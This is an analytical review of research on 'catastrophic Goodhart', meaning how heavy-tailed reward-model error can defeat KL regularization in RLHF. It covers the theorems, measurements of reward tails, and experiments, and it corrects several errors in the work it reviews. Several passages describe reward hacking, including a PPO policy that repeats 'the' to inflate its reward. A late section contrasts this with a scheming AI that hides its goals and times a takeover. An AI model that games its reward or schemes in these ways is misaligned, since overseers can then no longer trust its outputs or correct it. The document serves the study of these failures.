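This statement is false as written because it omits the condition that X and V are independent. If V is standard normal and the error is X = −2V, all the stated conditions hold, but the score is −V, so maximizing it lowers utility without limit. The omission is probably a slip, since the heading above the theorem and the discussion of limitations both include the condition.

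More seriously, the printed proof is circular. It splits the outputs at the median score and shows that average utility is at least half the average of the lower-scoring outputs plus half the overall average. It then assumes that the overall average is infinite in the limit, which is the conclusion it is meant to prove.

A short argument does work. For any reward, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective multiplies the base probability of each output by e^(U/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This is a standard formula, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, take as their starting point. Since U = X + V, the factor splits in two:

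e^(U/β) = e^(X/β) · e^(V/β).

If X and V are independent under the base policy, the first factor changes only the distribution of the error, and the second, e^(V/β), changes only the distribution of utility. Utility therefore has the same distribution at the optimum as it would if the score had no error. As β falls, the second factor puts more weight on high utilities, and because V has no upper bound, average utility grows without limit. If V is standard normal, its average at the optimum is 1/β, which is 1 at β = 1 and 10 at β = 0.1.

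Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive that the gain in average utility equals the covariance, under the base policy, between V and e^(U/β) divided by its average. Independence makes this covariance positive, but without it the covariance can have either sign, depending on whether the outputs with very high scores tend to be good or bad.

The short argument also requires the average of e^(U/β) to be finite, since otherwise the probabilities can't be rescaled to add up to 1. The theorem needs this for every positive β. Normal distributions satisfy the requirement, but some light-tailed distributions don't. For example, if V is exponential with mean 1, the average of e^(V/β) is infinite when β is 1 or less. No optimum exists for those values, which include the small values of β that the theorem is about.

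If the error is normal and V is exponential, average utility at the optimum is β/(β − 1), which grows without limit as β falls towards 1. If instead the error X is exponential with mean 1 and V is standard normal, an optimum exists only for β above 1, and average utility there is 1/β, which stays below 1. Under threshold selection with the same two distributions, average utility also had a limit of 1. So in both models of optimization, even a light-tailed error can limit the gain in utility to a fixed amount.

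### Would training find the bad policies?

Corollary 1 shows that policies with high reward and no gain in utility exist, but not that training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, calling them only "one family of high-performing policies". When reward is heavy-tailed, the penalized objective has no maximum for training to approach, so the result depends on the path training takes. They think the KL divergence might go to zero, but that reward and divergence are more likely to both go to infinity, which could allow utility to grow as well.

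The power law supports this view. Consider the outputs that score above 10,000, and compare three policies that differ only in how often they produce them:

| How often the policy produces scores above 10,000 | Rise in average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Net gain at β = 1 | Net gain at β = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,600 | 9.5 | 0.012 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 time in 100 | 150 | 0.22 | 150 | 40 |
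| Always | 15,000 | 27.6 | 15,000 | 1,200 |

The policy closest to the base does better than the base policy but gets only a small part of the available reward. If training can make high-reward outputs more common at all, the objective favours making them much more common, even with an extremely strong KL penalty.

Theorem 2 only loosely limits the average utility of the policy that always produces outputs scoring above 10,000. With standard normal utility, a divergence of 27.6 nats could change the average by as much as 7.4 in either direction. The actual change depends on the quality of those outputs. If the error is independent of utility and has a much heavier tail, the 2023 theorem on threshold selection applies directly to them, and their average utility is close to the base policy's. So although a growing divergence allows utility to rise, there is no particular reason to expect that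 it will.

Reinforcement learning also can't make extreme outputs more common until the policy has produced some, because it adjusts the policy according to the scores of the policy's own outputs. In this example, the base policy scores above 10,000 once in a trillion outputs. Training could still reach such scores gradually, for instance if some feature of the text raises the score a little each time it appears, but it would then pass through many policies that differ visibly from the base policy.

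A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* objected that developers would notice the problem, because a few outputs that score highly enough to change the policy despite being rare should be easy to spot as outliers during training. The author who replied called this a fair criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in a sentence about how hard such a policy could be to tell apart from the base policy. The author worried mainly about future methods that optimize better or that people can't inspect, but had no particular sense that the field was moving that way.

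Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple estimated the highest average reward possible at each level of KL divergence, for a 1-billion-parameter model on summarization and a 7-billion-parameter model on a safety task. They then trained the models with PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. Even the best runs from an extensive search over settings stayed well below the estimated limit, while best-of-N sampling came close to it.

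So the existence of a policy with high reward and low divergence is weak evidence that these algorithms will find it. The experiment provides less evidence about the extreme tail, because the researchers estimated the limit from 10,000 samples per prompt. They would usually have missed any output much rarer than one in 10,000, and Theorem 1 relies on far rarer outputs.

### The objection from finite texts

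A real language model's reward has a maximum, so the authors call it only approximately heavy-tailed, and Theorem 1 can't hold for every M. How closely the theorem still applies depends on the size of the maximum. If the power law in the examples stops at a million, a policy can still raise average reward by 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.0004 nats. If it stops at 20, the same rise would require moving more than half of all outputs close to the maximum, which can't happen while the policy stays close to the base policy. A maximum alone therefore gives little protection. Mroueh notes that for rewards between −B and B, the average can rise by at most B·√(2·KL). With B equal to a million, this bound would allow a rise of about 28,000 at 0.0004 nats. Mroueh also considers bounded rewards an unrealistic assumption, because the last layer of a typical reward model can return any number.

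A finite set of texts changes one conclusion, because the objective now has a maximum. For the power law that stops at a million, with β = 1, the optimal policy almost always produces outputs that score within a few points of a million, and its divergence from the base policy is about 53 nats. Exact maximization would therefore move the policy far from the base unless β were in the tens of thousands. This makes it more important to know which other circumstances would keep a policy close to the base while its reward increases greatly.

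### Three circumstances in which the authors expect failure

*Catastrophic Goodhart* describes three situations in which a developer who relies on KL regularization is likely to get no gain in utility.

In one of them, the developer maximizes a bounded function of the average reward, such as a sigmoid that levels off at 1, minus the KL penalty. (The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign, which must be a misprint because it would reward divergence.) Once the average reward is high, raising it further adds almost nothing, so the remaining way to improve the objective is to reduce the divergence. The policies from Theorem 3 get arbitrarily close to the objective's upper limit of 1. Any policy within 0.01 of that limit has a penalty of at most 0.01. With β = 1 and standard normal utility, its average utility is therefore at most 0.14 above the base policy's.

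This is close to a proof, but the objective is unusual. It applies the bounded function to the average over all outputs, whereas developers normally train on each output's score. Bounding each output's score has the opposite effect, because an output that appears one time in a thousand can then add at most a thousandth of the score's range to the average. The 2024 post recommends bounded rewards as a remedy.

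In the second situation, which is closer to practice, the developer limits the divergence or adjusts β during training to hold it near a target. Theorem 2 then puts a ceiling on average utility, which the authors think would probably end up near the base level. They base this on a toy model in which a policy can vary the true quality of its answers, how often it *hacks* the reward by producing an output with an extremely high error, and how severe each hack is. If the divergence is fixed, making the hacks more severe requires either fewer hacks or lower quality. When the score is already high, lowering quality reduces it much less than hacking less often does.

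The paper gives no numbers, but we can work out an example from the earlier distributions. Let utility be standard normal, let the error follow the 1/x³ power law independently of utility, and let the KL limit be 1 nat. Using half a nat to improve quality raises average utility from 0 to 1. Using the other half to make large errors more frequent puts errors above 10,000 in 2.2% of answers, which adds about 330 points to the average score.

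If the hacks become more severe, with errors above 100,000, hacking at the same frequency adds another 0.15 nats of KL divergence. If the policy offsets this by hacking less often, the frequency falls to 1.7% and hacking adds about 2,540 points to the score. If it offsets this by reducing quality instead, average utility falls from 1 to 0.84 and hacking adds about 3,290 points. Reducing quality therefore gains about 750 more points than hacking less often, for a loss of 0.16 in utility. As the hacks become more severe, the score gained per unit of utility lost grows, until almost none of the KL divergence is used to improve quality.

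The toy model explains how a limit on divergence could go wrong, but it assumes that quality and hacking can be adjusted separately, which is a form of independence, and that training can find ever more severe hacks. If a reward model's errors level off at some moderate size, trading quality for more hacking stops being worthwhile, and some of the allowed divergence still goes toward quality.

The third situation is the most general. Successfully maximizing the penalized objective always produces very high proxy reward, and there are several arguments that extreme optimization of an imperfect measure reduces utility. One, which the paper cites from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, is that when resources are limited, a system takes them away from goals that its measure leaves out. This argument doesn't depend on KL divergence or heavy tails. If it is right, utility can fall below the base policy's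 level, which is worse than the outcome in Corollary 1.

### When true utility is heavy-tailed too

Corollary 1 assumes light-tailed utility. If utility is heavy-tailed, Theorem 1 applies to it as well as to reward, and a small divergence no longer limits either. When a reader asked what happens to average utility if error and utility are both heavy-tailed, an author replied that it "could be anything", including infinite utility together with an error of minus infinity, at arbitrarily low divergence.

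Some of these outcomes are much worse than no improvement. Suppose a few outputs are extremely harmful but the reward model rates them as extremely good, so an output with utility −10,000 scores 10,000. If the scores follow the power law in the first table, the policy in that table's second row raises average reward by 9.5 and lowers average utility by 9.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.012 nats. The penalty then fails to prevent harm even though the policy stays very close to the base policy.

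Predicting anything in this case requires knowing how error and utility are related and how the optimization works. The author explained that if error and utility are independent and optimization is threshold selection, the one with the heavier tail goes to infinity and the other returns to its starting level, unless the tails are very similar. The author considered independence "pretty unrealistic" and thought the result would depend mostly on the quality of the outputs with extremely high error. The reader concluded that almost any real outcome of Goodhart's law could then be justified.

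The author still expected error to have the heavier tail by default, partly because agents that exploit a flawed reward often reach very high values of it. Also, most everyday measures work only because people notice and correct them when they stop tracking what matters. The author added that errors might stay smaller than utility if the reward model were as capable as the policy and kept receiving new data. Such a reward model would change during training, but all four theorems assume a fixed one.

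## Experiments: the tails of real reward models and artificially heavy-tailed error

Corollary 1 assumes a heavy-tailed proxy reward, and only measurement can show whether real reward models produce one. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* reported an informal check in May 2024. It found no reward above 100 in two open reward models, with about 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and took this as consistent with light tails. But the maximum is weak evidence about the tails unless we also know the spread. In 30,000 draws, the highest value is typically about 4 standard deviations above the mean for a normal distribution and about 39 for the power law 1/x³.

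### The measurements

*Catastrophic Goodhart* reports fuller measurements on two reward models from 2023. One is an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B, an open language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the other is the larger Starling 7B-alpha, from Berkeley. Both had performed reasonably well on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

Each model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with every token picked uniformly at random. (The paper's text names Llama 7B-chat as the second scorer, but that is a chat model, and the captions name Starling.) Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens. Meta's Llama 2 7B-chat generated these by continuing from five random tokens, sampling from its unmodified probabilities.

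Random tokens show how a reward model handles very strange input. Text generated by Llama is more relevant to the theorems, which concern the rewards of the base policy's outputs.

### How to read a tail from a sample

A *probability plot* compares a sample with a chosen distribution. The researcher sorts the scores and plots each one against the value expected at that rank under the chosen distribution. If the distribution fits, the points lie on a straight line. If the chosen distribution is normal and the scores have a heavier upper tail, the points at the upper end rise above the line.

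Many light-tailed distributions, such as the exponential, also have heavier tails than the normal, so a second plot uses the exponential as the reference. The following values show why the second plot helps.

| Distribution | Value exceeded 1 time in 20 | 1 time in 400 | 1 time in 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
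| Power law, 1/x³ | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |

Each column to the right makes the event 20 times rarer, which is a fixed step along the horizontal axis of an exponential plot. The exponential distribution rises by 3 at each step, so its plot is a straight line. The normal distribution rises by 1.2 and then 0.9, so its curve bends downwards. The power law rises by 4.7 and then 12.6, so its curve bends upwards, and with enough data its slope would grow without limit.

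The *Hill estimator* measures how heavy a tail is. It divides each of the k highest scores by the (k+1)th highest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail follows a power law 1/x^α, the result is close to 1/α, or 0.33 for 1/x³. Researchers don't know in advance where the tail begins, so they plot the estimate for many values of k and look for a range where it stays roughly constant.

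For the power law, the estimate is about 0.33 whether k covers the top 5% of the sample or the top 0.1%. For a standard normal distribution, it is about 0.21 for the top 5%, 0.13 for the top 1% and 0.08 for the top 0.1%. A positive estimate is therefore evidence of a heavy tail only if it stays about the same as k shrinks, but at small k there are few scores to average.

The estimator also detects only power laws, so the estimate drifts towards zero even for a log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed enough for Theorem 1. Adding a constant to every score changes the estimate too, although a reward model's zero point is arbitrary because only differences between scores matter under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the top three scores are 10, 8 and 6 and the next is 5, the estimate is 0.45, but adding 10 to every score lowers it to 0.18.

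### What the plots showed

The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts both looked approximately normal, though Starling's had a longer tail on the left, towards low rewards. On the exponential plot, the scores bent downwards, as light-tailed scores should, and the Hill estimate never stabilized. The downward bend is the better evidence of light tails, because log-normal scores would have bent upwards.

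Starling's scores for random tokens are harder to interpret. They were slightly skewed to the right, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution. The exponential plot was compatible with a light or a heavy tail, though it contained one outlier that could indicate a heavy one. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. An estimate of 0.20 would imply a power law with an exponent of 5, but the top 5% of a normal sample centred on zero would give nearly the same estimate. Kwa and colleagues call the result ambiguous and give more weight to the results for Llama texts, since Llama is a more reasonable base policy than a random token generator.

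That choice is right for the theorems, but 16,000 samples are too few to show the much rarer outputs that Theorem 1 relies on.

### Searching for extreme rewards

To look further into the tail, the researchers ran an automated search that repeatedly replaces tokens in a sequence to increase Starling's score. The search ran for 1,000 rounds on sequences of 133 tokens. The highest reward it found was 2.2377, for a text with a log-probability of −1,339.70 under Llama.

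Consider a policy that behaves like Llama 99% of the time and produces this text the other 1%. Its KL divergence from Llama is approximately

0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats.

The paper reports a gain in average reward of 0.02571, but it prints the calculation as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), which is only 0.019. The reported gain would be correct if the average base reward were −0.3329, so the printed calculation probably dropped a minus sign. Either gain is very small for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Even with the larger one, the policy scores worse than Llama on the penalized objective for any β above about 0.002.

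Selecting Llama's best outputs would be far more efficient. At a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, a policy could produce only the top-scoring 1/630,000 of those outputs. If rewards were normally distributed, this would raise their average by about 4.9 standard deviations.

With β = 1, producing the search's text more often would be worthwhile only if its reward were more than about 1,300 points above average, but it was about 2.6 points above. The text is practically random to Llama, which gives each token in it a probability of about 1 in 24,000 on average, compared with 1 in 32,000 for a random pick from its vocabulary.

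But the calculation uses the probability of one exact text, and any particular text of 133 tokens is improbable. If Llama gave every token in an ordinary answer of that length a probability of one in three, making that answer appear 1% of the time would still require a KL divergence of about 1.4 nats. Theorem 1 depends on how often the base policy produces *any* output with a reward above a threshold, and such outputs together may be far more common than the one the search found. The 13.35 nats therefore show that this text is useless to a policy, but they don't measure how heavy the reward's tail is.

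A more informative result comes from a search aimed directly at high rewards, which never found one above 2.24. If Starling gave enormous rewards to texts that were easy to reach by changing a few tokens at a time, the search would probably have found some. "Catastrophic Goodhart" acknowledges that the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a stronger method might do better.

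### From the tail of the reward to the tail of the error

These measurements all use the proxy reward U. Measuring the error X would require the true utility V of the same outputs, which nobody has. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that a light-tailed reward strongly indicates a light-tailed error. It acknowledges in a footnote that X and V could both be heavy-tailed and cancel out, but calls this unusual.

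How much this gap matters depends on the theorem. Theorem 3 is about the tail of the reward U, whatever the error looks like, so measuring U tests its premise directly. The positive results, Theorems 4 and 6, depend on the tail of the error X. They also require error and utility to be independent, and in that case a heavy upper tail in the error would show up in the reward, because ordinary variation in utility couldn't cancel it out.

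If error and utility aren't independent, heavy-tailed error could stay hidden. Suppose a few outputs are extremely harmful but receive ordinary scores. An output with utility −1,000 and a score of 1 has an error of 1,001. Such outputs could make the error heavy-tailed while the rewards looked ordinary. Optimizing the score would neither favor nor avoid them.

Another limitation is that both reward models were small and trained on comparisons between chatbot answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* predicts heavy tails mainly in open-ended environments where reward comes from real outcomes. For instance, agents that exploit a flaw in a physics simulator often reach values thousands of times higher than normal. An agent rewarded for expected wealth might do best by accepting a tiny chance of hacking its own bank account or causing hyperinflation. Measurements on two chatbot reward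 models are weak evidence about either case.

### Measurements from 2026

Later studies have mostly also found that the rewards of ordinary answers are light-tailed. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) took two partial answers by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. They had the model complete each one 5,000 times and scored the results with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model. The scores were irregularly distributed in the bulk, but in the upper tail the logarithm of the density followed a parabola, as it does for a normal distribution.

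Li and colleagues present these as representative of a pattern they saw across prompts and models. They also apply it by fitting a normal curve to the highest scores from a small sample to predict the best score in a much larger one. Search guided by these predictions reached higher rewards than best-of-N for the same amount of computation. That supports the normal fit, but only slightly beyond the observed scores.

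Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like their training prompts. But rewards had heavier tails when a policy learned to exploit a reward model's flaws under a KL penalty, so light tails on ordinary answers may not last once optimization begins.

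A third study uses "heavy tail" in a different sense, which makes it appear to disagree. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, calculated a Hill estimate for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But they first rescaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and their version of the estimator measures how densely responses cluster near the maximum. Their model of the tail puts one response in 1,024 in the upper half of the range when the estimate is 0.1, and half of the responses there when it is 1. A heavy tail in this sense means that high scores are common, while Theorem 1 requires rare, enormous scores.

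Their result suggests that the shape of the reward distribution varies from prompt to prompt, though some of the variation is noise. Hsu and colleagues set k to the square root of the sample size in their experiments, which is 32 for 1,024 responses, and an estimate from 32 values is typically off by about 18%. They warn that the noise becomes severe with fewer than 50 responses. Real differences between prompts would still matter for the 2024 measurements, because a pooled sample of 16,000 texts could easily miss a heavy tail that occurs on only a few prompts.

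### Best-of-N with chosen distributions

The measured rewards looked light-tailed, so they couldn't be used to study what happens when error is heavy-tailed. After reviewers commented, *Catastrophic Goodhart* added two experiments with artificially heavy-tailed error.

One experiment simulates best-of-N without a language model. It draws utility V and error X independently and picks the sample with the highest sum, U. N runs from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials. V has a standard deviation of 2 and X has a standard deviation of 1, so in ordinary cases U mostly reflects utility, and its correlation with V is 0.89. Because best-of-N is a form of selection, the simulation tests the 2023 theorems and not the one about the KL penalty.

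Some of the draws come from *t-distributions*, which are bell-shaped but have power-law tails. With k degrees of freedom, the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x^k. One error follows a Lévy distribution, whose tail is too heavy for a finite mean or variance, so its standard deviation can't be set to 1.

| Error X | Utility V normal | Utility V from a t-distribution, 10 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
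| Normal | V keeps rising | V keeps rising |
| Log-normal | V peaks at an N of about 100 to 1,000 | V peaks at an N of about 100 to 1,000 |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | V peaks at an N of about 100 to 1,000 | V peaks at an N of about 100 to 1,000 |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | V peaks at an N of about 100 to 1,000 | V peaks at an N of about 100,000, according to the caption |
| Lévy | V never rises clearly above 0 | V never rises clearly above 0 |

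If utility and error are both normal, the calculated average utility of the highest-scoring of 65,536 draws is about 7.7. If the error instead comes from the t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, average utility peaks at about 4 with 100 to 200 draws and falls to about 0.6 at 65,536. The two errors have the same standard deviation, so the correlation between score and utility is the same in both cases. The peak occurs at a realistic amount of selection, since Hsu and colleagues tested best-of-N with real language models up to N = 1,024.

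The peak at 100,000 can't be right as stated, because N stops at 65,536. A calculation with the same distributions gives a peak at roughly 50,000, which would look close to 100,000 on a logarithmic axis. In theory, utility declines after the peak, as described in the caption, but the average falls by less than 1% between the peak and the largest N, far too little for 100 trials to detect.

This late peak also shows how slowly the theorem can take effect. The error's tail falls as 1/x⁵ and the utility's as 1/x¹⁰, so the conditions of Theorem 5 are easily met and average utility must eventually return to zero. But a designer who keeps the best of 10,000 outputs could still gain from more selection.

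In the pair with log-normal error and t-distributed utility, utility has the heavier tail, because a log-normal tail is lighter than any power law. Theorem 5 therefore doesn't apply, and in the limit, extreme scores come from extreme utility and selection succeeds. But for a standard log-normal rescaled to this spread, utility would start to recover only when N had more than 40 digits. Over any practical range, the error behaves as if it had the heavier tail. Comparing the tails in the limit can therefore give the wrong answer in practice, and it would be more useful to estimate how often errors of realistic size occur.

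### Reinforcement learning with a built-in heavy tail

The other experiment used PPO to train Pythia 1B, a language model with a billion parameters. A reward model derived from the same model served as true utility. The proxy reward was this utility plus an error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared in the response. Training used an adaptive KL penalty with a target of 0.5 and no reward clipping.

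Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than normal. Later, its responses were largely "the" repeated, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Responses were at most 256 tokens long, so the bonus must have grown steeply. If it started at 1 and grew by a fixed percentage with each "the", it must have grown by at least 8% each time.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* concludes that the basic pattern can occur in RLHF when the error is heavy-tailed. It adds that failure is not inevitable and that the result depends on the settings, since clipping the rewards would have prevented it. This is a fair reading of the experiment, in which a KL target did not stop a policy from optimizing an absurd reward. The experiment can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose the error themselves and made it easy to find. A language model uses "the" constantly,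 so it can increase its reward a little at a time without having to find a rare output with a very high reward.

The outcome also differs from the one in Corollary 1, where almost all answers look normal, because the damage here is obvious. Filling a response with "the" makes it worse, so error and utility are strongly dependent, and true utility probably fell below its starting level instead of returning to it. The paper reports the proxy reward and two sample responses, but not the KL divergence the policy reached or its average true utility. Without those figures, the run demonstrates reward hacking under a KL target more than it tests the theorem.

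Zhang and colleagues ran a more systematic version in 2026. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO for up to 1,500 steps, with β = 1. A small reward model supplied the proxy reward, and a stronger one, not used in training, served as the *gold reward model*, a stand-in for true utility. They evaluated the policy on 128 new prompts every ten steps.

To make the reward heavy-tailed, they raised the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With power 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. If the original scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the new tail can be as heavy as e^(−x^(1/4)), up to constants, which meets the definition of heavy-tailed used for Theorem 1. As training moved the policy away from its starting point, the proxy reward generally kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then collapsed. The gap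 between the two was much clearer with the transformed scores than with the originals.

This comparison is better than the one with "the", because the researchers measured the divergence and a substitute for true utility, and also ran the original reward. But raising scores to the eighth power not only lengthens the tail but also shrinks all scores between −1 and 1 towards zero (0.3 becomes 0.00007, and 0.6 becomes 0.017). The policy then learns almost nothing from differences between ordinary answers, which could lower quality even without a heavy tail.

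As a check, Zhang and colleagues instead added heavy-tailed random noise to the rewards and saw the same general pattern. This keeps the differences between ordinary answers. But if the noise is new each time, no text reliably gets a high error, so the policy has nothing to exploit, and a collapse would come from erratic training.

The power transformation never changes which of two answers scores higher, so best-of-N would pick the same answers with or without it. But under a KL penalty, the size of the scores also matters, so the same ranking can be safe on one scale and dangerous on another.

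## What changed between the posts and the paper, and what reviewers asked for

The authors added the best-of-N simulation and the training run that rewarded the word "the" after the paper's first public version, in July 2024, and before NeurIPS published it. They had already made larger changes to the argument. The table compares the two posts of May 2023, taken together, with the post of May 2024 and the two versions of the paper.

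| | Posts, May 2023 | Post, May 2024 | Paper, July 2024 | Paper, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of optimization | Threshold selection | Maximizing reward minus a KL penalty | KL penalty, with threshold selection in an appendix | KL penalty, with threshold selection in the main text |
| Independence of error and utility | Assumed for both failure and success | Needed only for success | Needed for success, and for both threshold theorems | As in July |
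| Condition on V for failure | Finite mean, and a tail lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor | Light-tailed | Light-tailed under a KL penalty, as in 2023 for threshold selection | As in July |
| Condition on V for success | Finite mean, no upper bound | Light-tailed | Light-tailed under a KL penalty, as in 2023 for threshold selection | As in July, but with no upper bound under a KL penalty either |
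| Empirical content | None | An informal check of the highest rewards from two reward models | Reward distributions of two reward models, and a search for extreme rewards | As in July, plus two experiments with artificially heavy-tailed error |
| Stated limits | Training may not work like selection, and independence is a strong assumption | Training may not find the bad policies, and nothing is certain if V is heavy-tailed | Training may not find the bad policies, independence seems to fail in practice, and the search was incomplete | As in July, plus a warning that the training result depends on its settings |
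| Headline claim | Whether hard selection pays off depends on the error's tail | Heavy-tailed error can defeat a KL penalty too | KL regularization does not mitigate heavy-tailed error | As in July |

### The price of dropping independence

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* opens by describing two changes from the 2023 posts. Thomas and Kwa replaced threshold selection with maximization under a KL penalty, and they dropped the assumption that error and utility are independent, which they now considered the weakest part of the earlier work. They gave up two things in exchange, so the new failure result isn't simply a stronger version of the old one.

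The paper had to restrict utility more tightly than the 2023 posts, which allowed heavy-tailed utility as long as the error's tail was sufficiently heavier. For example, if error X and utility V satisfy Pr(X > x) = 1/x³ and Pr(V > x) = 1/x⁵, Theorem 5 applies, and hard selection returns average utility to its value before selection. Corollary 1 does not cover this case because it requires light-tailed utility.

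Corollary 1 also reaches a weaker conclusion than Theorem 5, which describes what happens to anyone who selects hard enough. The corollary shows only that some policies get a very high score with no gain in utility. Such policies can exist even when the score is an excellent guide to quality. For example, suppose utility V is standard normal and the error is e^(3V), so that better outputs have larger errors. The score then ranks every output correctly, and keeping the best-scoring thousandth gives an average utility of 3.4.

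Corollary 1 still applies, because the score is heavy-tailed and utility is light-tailed. Under the base policy, about one output in a billion has a utility above 6. If a new policy produces such outputs six times in 10,000, its average score rises by more than 39,000, but its average utility rises by only 0.004, and its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.007 nats. Yet the score is good, and a designer who optimized it further would get very high utility.

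*Catastrophic Goodhart* still assumes independence for its positive result, that optimization gives high utility when the error is light-tailed, but its abstract omits the condition. The abstract of the May 2024 post states the result for error that is both light-tailed and independent of utility. The paper's abstract requires only light-tailed error, as do the abstracts in the ICML and NeurIPS listings. Without independence the claim is false, and an error of −2V is a counterexample, as it is for Theorem 4. The paper's introduction includes the condition, but someone who read only the abstract could conclude that a reward model is safe to optimize if its errors are light-tailed.

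### Threshold selection becomes supporting evidence

The 2023 posts were entirely about threshold selection. By July 2024 the authors had moved it to an appendix, where they used it to show that the importance of heavy tails is "not just a quirk of KL divergence". They considered a KL penalty or a cap on the divergence the most realistic model of RLHF, and offered threshold selection as a different model with a similar pattern. In the November version they moved the two theorems on threshold selection back into the main text, still as support for the same point.

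There they cover the case that Corollary 1 leaves open, in which the policy moves far from the base. But they again require error and utility to be independent, so the paper has no general result for high divergence when the two are dependent.

In notes from the ICML conference in Vienna, Kwa recalled that an information theorist had seen good theoretical reasons for the two settings to behave alike. Kwa described the second setting as best-of-N, although the July version proved its theorems for threshold selection. The two methods give similar KL divergences. Keeping the top 1/N of outputs gives ln N, while best-of-N gives ln N − (N − 1)/N if no two outputs tie. For N = 1,000, these are 6.9 and 5.9 nats. Two months earlier, one of the authors had told a reader of the 2024 post that the threshold results should carry over to best-of-N, without proving it. The simulation in the November version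 tests that expectation.

### From alignment plans to chatbots

The 2023 posts applied the theorems to people rating alignment plans written by AI, while the 2024 post and the paper apply them to RLHF. This change made the central question much easier to investigate, because researchers can run thousands of texts through an open reward model but can't collect thousands of superhuman alignment plans and plot the ratings. The plots in the July version took about 5 hours on one Nvidia H100, a processor built for AI work, and the search for extreme rewards took another 8 hours.

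The change also moved the evidence away from the authors' main worry, heavy-tailed error in future systems that earn reward from real-world outcomes. "Catastrophic Goodhart" mentions those systems only as a reason the light tails it reports might not last.

The practical advice also became more concrete. Thomas and Kwa could now recommend something a developer can build, such as a reward with an upper limit, rather than ask for reasons to trust an evaluator.

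The July paper left out a passage from the 2024 post comparing catastrophic Goodhart to a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI with hidden goals cooperates until it can seize power. The two sound similar because a policy showing catastrophic Goodhart behaves normally almost all the time and very rarely does something extreme. The authors thought the resemblance was superficial. An AI planning a coup would understand its own situation and time its move to maximize the chance of success. Catastrophic Goodhart requires no hidden goals and no such understanding, and the frequency of the extreme outputs is unrelated to when a coup would work. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because a better reward or a different penalty could prevent catastrophic Goodhart but would not necessarily change a scheming AI's goals.

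### What forum readers changed

Readers of the 2023 posts mostly criticized the independence assumption, and this criticism had the largest effect on the theory. After the 2024 post appeared, one author added a note to the old discussion directing a critic to the new post.

The new post answered only part of the criticism. One reader had suggested that error and utility might follow a joint distribution whose contours are ellipses, so that outputs with enormous errors also tend to have enormous utility, positive or negative. If the contours are circles centred on zero, average utility is half the score at every score, provided the averages exist, and selection works however heavy the tails are. The 2023 theorems don't cover this case because the variables are dependent. When the tails are heavy, Corollary 1 doesn't cover it either, because utility is then heavy-tailed. The author who replied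 doubted that such distributions were natural, arguing that a feature that makes people irrationally approve of a plan probably exists to win approval and won't also have a huge effect on the plan's quality.

Another 2023 objection was about selection itself. If people judge alignment research partly by who produced it and mark down machine-written papers, a machine-written paper that still earns a top rating must make up for the penalty somehow. It may therefore differ a good deal from the human papers that usually earn top ratings, and the usual link between rating and quality may not hold for it. The RLHF version is less exposed to this problem because its theorems describe the scores and utilities of outputs that all come from the base policy.

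A reader of the 2024 post objected that extreme rewards would stand out in training. In response, the author now says it is "difficult" rather than "impossible" to distinguish a catastrophic policy from the base policy by its actions.

The two sides disagreed partly because they had different kinds of observation in mind. The policy in the earlier power-law example scores above 10,000 once in 1,600 answers. A developer who reads 100 answers at random has about a 6% chance of seeing such an answer. A developer who sorts 16,000 answers by score will find about ten at the top of the list, with scores thousands of times higher than a typical one. So "difficult" is accurate for someone who sees only the answers, but it is much too strong for the developers who run the training, because they also have the scores.

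The reader could think of one way around this. A model might come to value high reward for its own sake, work out how the reward function behaves, and then produce an extreme output that never occurred in training. The reader considered this story much more specific and speculative than the one in the post. The author's reply raised a similar possibility, that future agents might learn by imagining separate situations internally, without acting them out in a sequence that people could inspect. The reader's argument is stronger for the RLHF methods that the theorems model. The July paper does not repeat the claim about detection.

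The same reader also pointed out that one sentence in the post had its two policies swapped, and complained that the post used "prior policy", "base policy" and "reference policy" for the same thing. The author corrected the sentence and settled on "base policy".

### What conference reviewers changed

According to an appendix to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the best-of-N simulation and the PPO run were added in response to reviewers. The appendix doesn't name the conference, but the July version, posted just before ICML, lacks both experiments, so the feedback presumably came from the NeurIPS reviewers. The paper doesn't describe their other comments or which assumptions they questioned.

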